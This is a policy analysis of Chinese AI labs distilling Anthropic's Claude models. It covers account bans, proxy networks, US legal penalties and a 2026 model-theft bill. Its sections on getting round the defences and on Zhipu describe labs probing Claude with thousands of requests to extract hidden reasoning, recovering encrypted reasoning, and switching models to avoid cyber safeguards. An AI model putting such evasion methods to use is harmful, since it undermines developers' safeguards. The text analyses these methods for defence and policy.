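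Whatever happened with Kimi K3, a new release can give a banned lab a reason to come back. Suppose a lab has collected so much from one Claude model that further answers would add only $2 million to the value of the lab's own model. If Anthropic then bans the lab, the lab loses $2 million at most. Later, Anthropic releases a better model, whose answers would be worth another $50 million to the lab. The ban took away only the lab's old accounts, and it can replace them with 5,000 new ones for $150,000, at the $30 each assumed earlier.

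Releases also come quickly. Anthropic (2026) dated the system card for Fable 5 (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) June 9, and the card for Fable 5.1 followed twelve weeks later. A lab that lost its accounts on the first day could have spent a month regaining access and still had nearly eight weeks with Fable 5 before Fable 5.1 arrived.

New releases also help the defender, because a developer can give a new model strict rules that would break customers' existing software if added to an old one. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 and 5.2. But older models usually stay on sale, so a copier can go back to them.

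### Bans

Proxy networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also sell Claude, so losing any one account has little effect. Replacing every account in the network of more than 20,000 mentioned earlier would cost about $600,000, at $30 each. If Anthropic banned 5% of them every week, the operator would spend $30,000 a week on 1,000 new accounts and pass the cost on to its users. A lab responsible for a tenth of the traffic would pay about $3,000 a week, less than the weekly wages of one engineer in the earlier cost estimate.

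Losing its whole first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts once would have raised Alibaba's costs by about 5%. Replacing the accounts would have cost about $150,000, or a tenth of a cent for each exchange Alibaba collected. An exchange of 8,000 tokens costs about two cents when bought at a tenth of Anthropic's official price.

It didn't have to wait for replacements either, because it already had a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning a shared pool can interrupt several labs at once, but those labs can also share the cost of replacing it. According to the US agencies, some labs have software that automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks the first.

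The most detailed account of what happens after a ban involves a platform serving virologists rather than AI labs. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated the platform, which gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned every associated account, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and other developers. The operator was back within days. Within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities and sending more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. If those measures together delayed a small operator by only a few days, an account ban alone is unlikely to delay a company like Alibaba for long.

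OpenAI had a similar experience with DeepSeek. It began raising concerns soon after R1 came out in January 2025 and, according to TechInformed, opened an investigation with Microsoft. Citing OpenAI's February 2026 memo to Congress, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that DeepSeek continued copying over the following year. The memo, as quoted by The News, describes accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI also told Congress it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences.

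Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one by one. If it had found both of Alibaba's pools before acting, Alibaba would have had no spare pool to switch to. But the lab under investigation keeps collecting answers until Anthropic acts. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a week's delay would have given it about 20 million more.

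### Getting round the defences

Fresh accounts don't help a lab much if the answers are no longer useful, so some labs looked for gaps in Anthropic's protections. One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

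At 8,000 tokens per request and the official price for Opus 4.6, that test would have cost about $2,400. Even if the defences had stopped 99.9% of the attempts, the lab would have found about twelve working methods. The percentage of attempts a defence blocks is therefore a poor measure of its strength. How soon the developer notices a working method and blocks it matters more.

DeepSeek and Moonshot found ways to recover reasoning that Anthropic had encrypted or summarised to keep it from distillers. Other labs avoided the defences by collecting other people's exchanges with Claude. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of people using Claude through third-party apps and routing services.

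A developer that spoils answers only for suspected copiers would miss these transcripts, because the person asking may have been an honest customer. A defence that applies to everyone still works on these transcripts. If Claude gives every customer a summary of its reasoning, the logs SenseTime can buy contain that summary rather than the full reasoning.

Anthropic thinks MiniMax set up its disguised proxy service to collect training data. Anthropic's evidence is that the service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but a company that just wanted to make money from the grey market might offer the same selection, since customers go there for American models.

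If MiniMax does both, its customers are paying for the harvest, so the campaign could cost nothing or even make money. In that case, with no penalty, copying would still be profitable even if a defence destroyed 99% of the harvest's value.

Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. People who thought they were using Kimi got Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using outside coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but saved the sessions and ran them through Claude afterwards. Most of that traffic began just as a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to gather material.

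Requests from real customers are more varied than the repetitive prompts that usually reveal a campaign, so relaying them probably makes the campaign harder to detect. They also give a lab the realistic tasks it needs to train a model for real work.

Relaying can turn a lab's own customers against it, a risk that buying accounts doesn't carry. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from cameras in Chengdu to what looked like Kimi, and the data went to an American company. Requests that DeepSeek relayed exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Customers like these could leave or complain to Beijing, even if Washington did nothing.

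### Zhipu changes its target

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted to make the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its researchers used public records of known vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately weak system. They then needed a strong model to produce solutions that GLM could learn from.

Zhipu tried Fable first, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Zhipu instead collected solutions from the best model of another American developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

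This is the best example so far of a defence changing a lab's behaviour without a penalty. It's denial, because Zhipu stopped using Fable when it no longer provided what Zhipu wanted, but it's also displacement, because Zhipu got its solutions from the other American developer instead. Anthropic protected its own model, but Zhipu lost only the difference in value between the two developers' solutions. If Fable's would have been worth $20 million and the other developer's were worth $15 million, Zhipu lost a quarter of the value and still had good reason to run the campaign.

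How much displacement sets a copier back depends on which model it can use instead. Anthropic's September report describes a researcher abroad who was studying dangerous forms of bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards blocked such work on the stronger Claude models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that they gave far less help than a more capable model would have. Zhipu lost less because it could switch to another company's best model.

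The safeguards that put Zhipu off are also unusually strict. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, they stop the model from doing certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. They apply to ordinary customers as well as copiers, which Anthropic accepts because it fears that people will use those skills to do serious harm. It can hardly block everyday programming, which many customers pay for and many labs want to copy.

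### Keeping a model off the market

By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Because of that restriction, a transfer station can't open thousands of accounts to use them. Someone could still steal an approved customer's login, but a small group of known customers is easier to watch.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic releases models of this class in two forms. Fable is for general use and has the extra safeguards, while Mythos has fewer restrictions. A lab that wants help with ordinary coding or reasoning may get most of what it needs from Fable and so have less reason to target Mythos.

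A developer that could earn $500 million a month from a new model would give up $1 billion by withholding it completely for two months, and honest customers would go without it for that time. Withholding makes sense for a few dangerous skills, but as a general defence against copying, it would probably cost the developer more than the copying does.

### Later defences in Claude

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could degrade or alter answers to suspected distillation requests without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic announced a change two days after the date on the system card. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

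A visible fallback immediately shows a copier which requests the developer has spotted. The copier can then stop paying for those requests and try something else, so the developer loses the main advantage of quietly spoiling answers. In September, the three US agencies recommended the kind of subtle alterations that Anthropic had backed away from in June. They also warned that some Chinese labs already check what they collect for tampering.

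Anthropic's other changes mostly concern Claude's reasoning. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. On some newer models, Anthropic has also introduced what it calls preserved thinking. Claude's full reasoning travels back and forth in encrypted form during a long conversation. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, a customer can no longer change earlier parts of the conversation and continue with that reasoning attached.

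The rule first covered only accounts created on or after August 31, where Anthropic saw most of the abuse, then applied to all accounts with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Honest developers whose software shortens long conversations as it goes have to change that software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

A related change makes bans more costly. On several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move what they have collected to new accounts after a ban. Anthropic can't take back text that a lab has already extracted, but a banned lab can now lose reasoning it hasn't yet managed to read. Previously, the lab lost only an account worth perhaps $30. If it now also loses $270 worth of unread reasoning, the ban costs it ten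 times as much. That is still well below the $3,750 per ban needed to stop a campaign like February's if the material collected was worth $100 million.

Anthropic can also ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. This raises the price of an account, though perhaps not by much, because the grey market already sells cheap iris scans.

The best evidence that the newer defences work came in October. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that these defences have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

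This would be a major success if the value of a harvest fell by the same percentage. With a 90% cut in value, the lab in the earlier example would just break even on the $10 million it spent, and with a 99% cut it would recover only $1 million.

But the value of a harvest probably falls more slowly than its volume. A 99% cut to one the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges, and Alibaba could choose to keep the most useful exchanges. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. Counting reasoning tokens also leaves out grades and finished programs, which Jiang's coding results suggest labs can use without seeing any reasoning.

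Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects on its own models, so part of the fall may come from copiers who learned to hide or moved to a rival's models. Reuters' anonymous source gave some outside support for a real decline, saying that better safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model. If the source is right, at least one lab hasn't easily replaced what it lost.

### Sharing evidence between developers

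Zhipu's switch to a rival's model is a good argument for developers to defend themselves together. If three developers each recognise 60% of proxy networks, and their misses are independent, they can recognise about 94% by sharing what they find, because only $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, of the networks escape all three. The real gain would be smaller, since a network that hides well from one developer probably hides well from the others.

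American developers exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but competition law makes them cautious. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Khawam cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that information sharing about distillation was still limited because companies weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed. He thinks courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks. But lawyers would have to assess each arrangement separately, and the fraudulent accounts may be gone by the time the lawyers finish.

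Khawam's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress put that position into law in 2015. Khawam wants Congress to do the same for AI security, so that a later administration can't simply withdraw the guidance.

This would be much easier than sanctions, because it wouldn't require the government to punish anyone or risk retaliation from Beijing. But it wouldn't stop a lab from copying a model whose developer had weak defences or chose not to take part.

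### Limits of company-reported evidence

Anthropic has an interest in how people read these records. It supports controls on chip exports and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, partly because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. It also had reason to make the threat look serious in September and its defences look good in October.

Some of Anthropic's disclosures are more credible because they are embarrassing. Anthropic admits that Alibaba quickly resumed after a ban, that the virology platform was back within days, and that several labs extracted reasoning Anthropic had tried to protect. The Zhipu account is more flattering because it makes Anthropic's newest model look better defended than a competitor's, and the competitor hasn't been able to respond by name.

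The records include only campaigns that Anthropic noticed, so they could also make bans look less effective than they are. When a lab returns after a ban and Anthropic catches it again, the report includes the ban's failure, but a lab that gives up produces no further activity to report.

Other sources partly support this account. The agencies and Anthropic's September report both accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from the companies. Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to TechInformed. This confirms that copiers also want reasoning from other models, but it doesn't show how they respond to losing access. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI industry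 relies on distillation.

The most independent evidence comes from China. For the report that AsiaOne published in November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. These documents avoid most of the selection problem because they didn't pass through an American developer's detection system. But they provide little evidence about bans, since a researcher describing a training method has no reason to mention how many accounts it took.

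Anthropic could run a better test. On Fable 5.1, preserved thinking applied only to accounts created from August 31 onwards, so Anthropic could compare how much reasoning copiers extracted through new and old accounts before and after the change. If extraction fell on the new accounts and stayed level on the old ones, the defence probably reduced copying. If it rose on the old accounts by as much as it fell on the new ones, the copiers had only switched accounts.

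## Legal analysis of the penalties a copying lab could face

A banned account costs a copier perhaps $30, or $300 if the copier also loses reasoning it hasn't managed to read. American law allows much larger penalties. Developers can sue, prosecutors can bring charges, and the government can restrict a lab's trade or freeze its assets without going to court. Whether these penalties would deter a lab in China depends on how much of the penalty would affect the lab and how likely the lab thinks it is to be penalized.

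| Instrument | What someone has to show | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The lab accepted the developer's terms, broke them and caused a loss | Compensation for the loss |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | The lab got into a computer without authorisation, or into parts of it that were off limits | Up to five years in prison for a first fraud offence, or compensation in a civil suit |
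| Economic Espionage Act | The lab stole a trade secret, meaning to benefit a foreign government | For an organisation, a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIP Act) | A foreign person knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant trade-secret theft that threatens the United States | At least five sanctions from a list of twelve, unless the president waives them |
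| Entity List | Officials have reasonable cause to believe the lab acts against American security or foreign policy interests | No American-controlled goods without a licence |
| Blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president has declared an emergency, and the lab meets the criteria in the sanctions order | Frozen assets and a ban on dealings with Americans |

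### Contract and computer-fraud claims

To win a contract claim, the developer has to show that the lab agreed to its terms, which for both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. A lab that opens Claude accounts under false names has agreed to the terms, but proving it requires tracing the accounts to the lab. A lab that goes through a transfer station may have agreed to nothing, because the station's suppliers opened the accounts. SenseTime is even further removed if, as Anthropic says, it bought transcripts from data vendors. The developer could accuse such labs of inducing someone else to break a contract, but it would have to prove that the labs knew about the terms and meant to cause the breach.

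Contract damages normally compensate the victim's loss without taking away the wrongdoer's gain. By the earlier estimate, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $30 million at the official price and $3 million at a tenth of that price. If a court awarded Anthropic the difference, Alibaba would pay $27 million. If what it extracted was worth $100 million, Alibaba would still gain about $70 million. Anthropic might not get even that much in damages, because it refuses to sell to Chinese companies and so would struggle to show that it lost a sale.

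The CFAA is the main American law against hacking. Khawam writes in Just Security that it may fit distillation better than trade-secret law does, because the labs used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully obtain information from a computer don't violate the CFAA by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers therefore probably commits no crime under the CFAA. A lab that uses a stolen login or returns after a ban faces more legal risk. Accounts opened under invented names fall somewhere in between, since Anthropic granted access, but only because the account holder lied.

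Developers can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. Under the law, loss is mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage. If Anthropic spent $2 million tracing a campaign, it could ask for roughly $2 million, however valuable the outputs were to the lab. A criminal case could cost the lab more, because federal sentencing law allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained.

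### Why outputs make poor trade secrets

Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A closed model's parameters easily qualify. It is harder to argue that the model's answers do, since the developer sells them to any customer. Federal trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, and a lab that trained its own model on those answers could argue that it did only that.

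If a lab lied to get its accounts, developers have a good reply to its claim of honest study, because trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret.

A developer suing over extraction can cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a company accused competitors of using software to copy millions of insurance quotes from its public website. The appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An extraction campaign is similar, but a defence lawyer would stress that the quotes were the actual contents of the database, whereas a distiller never gets the original model's parameters and trains a different model that behaves somewhat like it.

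Claude's full reasoning is probably the best candidate for a trade secret, because labs had to defeat Anthropic's protections to read it. Hiding the reasoning therefore strengthens a developer's legal position and also makes the collected outputs less useful for copying. A lab that collected only finished computer programs would be harder to convict.

If prosecutors could overcome these problems, the fine for economic espionage would suit the offence well. It can reach three times the value of the secret to the thief, including the research costs the thief avoided. For a harvest worth $100 million, that's $300 million. If the campaign cost $5 million and had a 95% chance of being detected, the lab would have reason to stop if it expected to pay the full fine in one of every three detected cases.

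The trade-secret question also undermines the PAIP Act, a sanctions law that took effect in 2023. The president reports offenders to Congress, and anyone in the report faces sanctions unless the president decides that a waiver serves the national interest. The first disputed issue in Law360's *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* (2023) is whether the stolen information is a trade secret. The act makes asset freezes mandatory for foreign individuals named in the report but lets the president decide whether to penalise a named company's executives. Khawam thinks the act would mostly duplicate other sanctions, with a weaker legal basis.

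Copyright law fits model extraction even less well. It protects human expression, and a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work whose sole author is a machine can't be copyrighted. Developers' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. Copyright doesn't cover the ability to write code or reason through a problem, which is what a copier wants. A developer that called training on its outputs infringement would also weaken its own defence against authors who object to its training on their books.

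### Reaching a defendant in China

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. Khawam expects criminal charges against people in China to be hard to enforce whichever law prosecutors choose. An indictment would still be a problem for an engineer who hoped to work abroad or attend foreign conferences, but it might have little effect on the company that ordered the copying.

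Companies with property outside China are more exposed to foreign court judgments. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services internationally, so a court is more likely to find something to seize. A start-up whose servers and bank accounts are all in China can ignore a foreign judgment. Lawsuits may therefore work best against large, established companies, which are probably also the most cautious.

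No court seems to have tested any of these theories. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, lists cases over smuggled chips, chip-design software and stolen trade secrets, but none over distillation. Khawam mentions no civil suit or indictment over distillation or a transfer station. The committee concedes that existing law doesn't always cover the newer kinds of conduct cleanly, but it still wants the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors under the Economic Espionage Act and the CFAA.

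The committee's report also suggests possible defendants. Chatfire, a wholesale relay service, supplies more than 70 smaller operators and handles over $1 million of model usage a day. CloseAI advertises "model distillation training" as a use for its service, which would help a prosecutor prove what CloseAI thought its customers were doing. Closing one large wholesaler could interrupt many smaller operators at once, although they would presumably look for another supplier.

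Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, doubts that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the civil trade-secret statute can deal with coordinated extraction with state links. That seems right for a lab with no assets outside its home country, because a $300 million fine that nobody can collect adds little to the expected penalty.

### Penalties without a trial

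The Commerce Department can put a lab on the Entity List without proving a crime. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the lab is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Khawam thinks the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already appears to meet that standard.

A listing would hurt some labs much more than others. Since January 2026, American officials have decided case by case whether to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers. The committee cites reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had Beijing's approval to buy H200s, and that more than 400,000 could reach leading Chinese firms. A listing under which officials refuse licences by default would cut Alibaba off from that supply. DeepSeek has less to lose if, as a senior American official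 said in February, it trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

The Entity List also binds suppliers, not the lab itself. According to the committee, many exporters know that civil penalties have tight caps, so they don't check their customers carefully enough. Would-be smugglers know that criminal violations are very hard to prove and that enforcement is short of resources. A rule to extend listings automatically to companies at least half owned by a listed firm would have made it harder to get around a listing through subsidiaries, but the US government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

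When Khawam wrote, a listed lab could also rent chips in someone else's data centre. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres narrows that gap for Chinese companies, whether or not they are listed.

Blocking sanctions go much further. They automatically cover any company the lab owns at least half of, and anyone who wilfully violates them can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. Foreign banks and cloud companies also often avoid sanctioned firms because they fear losing their own American business.

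IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict the flow of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception to halt restrictions on the video app TikTok. A lab that gives away its model as a free download could make a similar argument. If that argument succeeded, sanctions might stop the lab from selling services to Americans without stopping Americans from using its models.

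### Khawam's three phases

Khawam proposes using these powers in phases, starting with the Entity List. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list and refuse licences for them by default, with a narrow exception so that talks on AI safety could continue.

In the second phase, the president would issue a new order under IEEPA declaring an emergency over the foreign misappropriation of American AI capabilities. An existing order on cyberattacks might already cover distillation, but it allows only full blocking sanctions. The new order could include milder measures, such as barring American cloud companies from supplying a listed lab with computing for training. It would also let the Treasury freeze the assets of executives, researchers and engineers who took part in distillation campaigns, and of the proxy operators who supplied the accounts. Placing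 the labs on two other lists would designate them as part of China's military or surveillance sector and restrict American investment in them and Pentagon purchases from them.

If the labs carried on, the third phase would block them completely. The Treasury could then also sanction foreign cloud providers, operators of overseas computing clusters and chip smugglers who kept supplying them.

The plan's most interesting measures target individuals. A lab might accept a 5% chance of losing $500 million, but the engineer running the campaign could care more about being able to travel or keep a foreign bank account. The lab might have to pay more to staff the campaign or hire a proxy to run it. Neither would stop a campaign by itself, but wages are already a large part of the cost when tokens are cheap, so higher pay would make the campaign noticeably more expensive.

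Khawam would ease the pressure on labs that verifiably commit to ending their campaigns and dismantling the fraudulent accounts, but he doesn't set a deadline or say how much detected traffic would count as a breach. If Moonshot's detected traffic fell by 95% after a listing, Moonshot could say it had complied, while Anthropic might suspect that Moonshot had found a better proxy. A condition that officials could check might require the lab to help close named proxy services and to let an outside auditor trace its training data, though few companies would readily agree to the audit.

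The plan's third phase, full blocking, is an obvious weak point because it would disrupt American and allied companies and provoke Beijing the most. Khawam notes that American AI developers have little business in China for Beijing to punish, but he cites research showing that the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. A lab that doubts Washington would risk its supply of these metals has less reason to treat the earlier phases as warnings.

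### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), introduced in the U.S. House in April by Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, would give this process a firmer structure. As introduced, the bill gives the State Department 180 days to work with the agencies that oversee exports and determine which foreign entities have run "model extraction attacks" and which have supplied fraudulent accounts.

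The bill defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks a term that specifically forbids using outputs to train another model.

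Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of the traffic, including its volume and timing, its focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar clues to identify MiniMax in February, so the bill would let officials base penalties on the kinds of evidence developers already use to detect extraction.

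The three conditions leave at least one apparent gap because they all concern "such querying", and a lab that buys old logs does no querying. Officials could pursue the station that sold the logs if it also supplied accounts to customers in China, but the buyer might escape penalties. Penalties aimed only at querying could push more labs towards SenseTime's method.

Under the bill, the State Department would publish the names of attackers on its website for up to five years. A committee of export-control agencies would then have to vote on whether to put the attackers on the Entity List, and the president could impose blocking sanctions.

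The required vote covers only attacks made after the first assessment is complete. That assessment is due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the vote within 210. If officials use all the time available, the first vote could cover as little as 30 days of new activity. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 wouldn't trigger it, although the Commerce Department could still list the labs responsible under its existing powers. Excluding past attacks has some deterrent value, because a lab can still avoid the vote by stopping. The power to impose blocking sanctions, however, also covers past attacks.

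The bill does not require the government to punish anyone. The committee must vote but can vote no, and the president "may" impose sanctions. In a later Just Security article, Khawam defends this discretion because it lets the president delay a penalty, attach conditions to it or trade it for a change in behaviour. That helps with a lab that already expects punishment. But the labs are confident mainly because the government will probably decide not to act, and the bill allows that.

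The PAIP Act offers a compromise by presuming that an offender will face sanctions unless the president waives them. A similar rule for model extraction would leave room for bargaining but require the president to defend a decision not to act.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and sources differ on how far it got. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an online bill tracker, shows that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 and that a vote of the full House is pending. Khawam dates the committee's action to April 22. PolicySoup's tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists the bill only as referred to the committee, probably because the entry is out of date.

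Huizenga also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. His June text, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the public list. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate remained stalled on its own version.

It isn't clear whether the House version included Huizenga's proposal. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, includes an amendment of his, but it concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the model-theft bill.

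Congress also has a less confrontational option. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October on a proposal for federal guidance on countering distillation. Guidance could improve detection and help developers make the data a lab collects less useful, but it would add no penalty for the copying lab.

### Objections to the bill

Maldonado supports the bill but thinks its definition of an attack depends too much on terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid some fairly harmless conduct. Under the third condition above, a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms.

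The bill also sets no minimum size for an attack. A project like the one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, could count as an attack even if the researchers had opened their account honestly. The bill excludes training that follows the terms or has the owner's permission, but this exclusion protects only what the developer already allows.

Maldonado would instead require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. This seems a clear improvement. It would still cover the large campaigns that ran on fraudulent accounts, and ignoring small projects would reduce deterrence only a little.

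She also objects that the public list would probably rest on what AI companies told the government, and a wrongly named organisation could suffer serious harm. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each name, even where the sources stay secret. Khawam points out that sanctions and export listings already rest on undisclosed records, which courts accept but outsiders find hard to judge. He thinks the bill's annual reports to Congress would put more of the case on the record, including how much distillation contributed to each lab's models.

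Maldonado's remedy is still needed because the bill bars the State Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without permission. The agencies' September advisory shows the danger of not having a public summary, which would have given them a chance to explain the puzzling dates in their list of DeepSeek's teacher models.

Researchers and open-source developers also worry about how the law might develop. The bill applies to closed models and foreign entities, so an American academic would face no sanctions under it. Maldonado still wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing, in case later versions go further.

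Sanctions could harm Americans in another way, because many companies have built products on Chinese open models. Khawam admits that blocking a lab would raise hard questions for these companies and require cloud providers to screen their customers more carefully. He suggests licences for continued use and time to wind down existing arrangements. These measures would also help deterrence, because the government is more likely to impose a penalty that does less damage at home.

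### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their own models on internet text, often without asking, and may have broken websites' terms of service by doing so. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale." *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) calls the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems fraught.

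Khawam replies that the Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around deliberate restrictions, and that they operate in a rival country, where their technology can reach the military. Khawam also argues that authors can sue American developers in American courts, while developers have little hope of collecting from a lab in China, and that the government's interest in national security doesn't depend on whether the developers behaved well.

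The point about fraud is convincing where a lab used false identities or stolen cards. It doesn't support a penalty that rests only on breaking terms of service, because critics accuse American developers of breaking websites' terms too. The bill covers only foreign entities, so xAI, which Musk said had "partly" distilled from OpenAI, would face no penalty under it for conduct that could put a foreign company on the public list. Basing the law on fraud, as Maldonado proposes, would also make it easier to defend against the charge of a double standard.

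The security argument may satisfy Congress, but allies have less reason to accept that it excuses American companies. Their help matters because proxy networks and rented data centres are often outside both the United States and China. Maldonado also wants the US government to explain its own practices. The Defense Department wants AI models without usage limits that would restrict lawful military work, and recent research found that commercial models refuse up to 98% of relevant military requests. That gives officials a reason to retrain models to refuse less. She considers such retraining quite different from fraudulent extraction if the government has licensed the models, but thinks Congress should write the distinction into law.

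### Can penalties compete with Chinese subsidies?

A more basic objection is that penalties would hurt Chinese labs but probably wouldn't change what they want. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, a May article in *Lawfare*, that American penalties restrict what labs can get but leave in place the system that rewards them for getting it.

Under that system, any company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must first register and file a security assessment of more than 100 pages. By the end of 2025, 748 services had done so. Cities then compete to subsidise computing. A development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it uses others. Hangzhou's rates are 30% and 20%. A company that has built its software around subsidised Chinese chips finds it expensive to leave.

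Leaving China can also be dangerous. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion sale to Meta. The Chinese authorities barred its co-founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to abandon the deal.

Sun thinks American export controls strengthen this system. The controls make foreign chips scarcer, so labs rely more on subsidised Chinese ones. That dependence gives them more reason to serve the state's priorities, including acquiring AI capabilities quickly by any available route, such as distillation. When American developers catch the labs distilling their models, Washington calls for tighter controls, and the cycle repeats.

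The first two steps are plausible, since a shortage of foreign chips makes Chinese ones more attractive. The connection to distillation is weaker. Subsidised computing makes copying more useful, because a lab needs chips to train on what it collects, but it also makes the lab's own research cheaper, which reduces the advantage of copying. Sun gives no evidence about which effect is larger and says it is unresolved whether subsidies or easy access to American models do more to drive distillation.

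The vouchers Sun describes are also small compared with the possible gains from copying a model. Beijing's zone caps its support at 20 million yuan per company, a little under $3 million. If copying a model is worth $100 million, a subsidy of that size can hardly be the main reason to do it. Government contracts and permission to operate could be worth far more, but Sun doesn't estimate their value.

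His argument also applies to some penalties more than others. An Entity List designation and a ban on American cloud computing both restrict access to chips, so either could reinforce the loop by making Chinese chips more attractive. Freezing an engineer's foreign bank account or prosecuting a transfer station wouldn't have that effect.

Sun says that enforcement isn't futile. He writes that a December 2025 operation against a $160 million chip-smuggling network imposed real costs, and that every prosecution changes the calculation for others who might break the law. But he argues that penalties can't remove the demand for better AI. If penalties closed off distillation, he expects labs would turn to their own research, open models and licensed technology.

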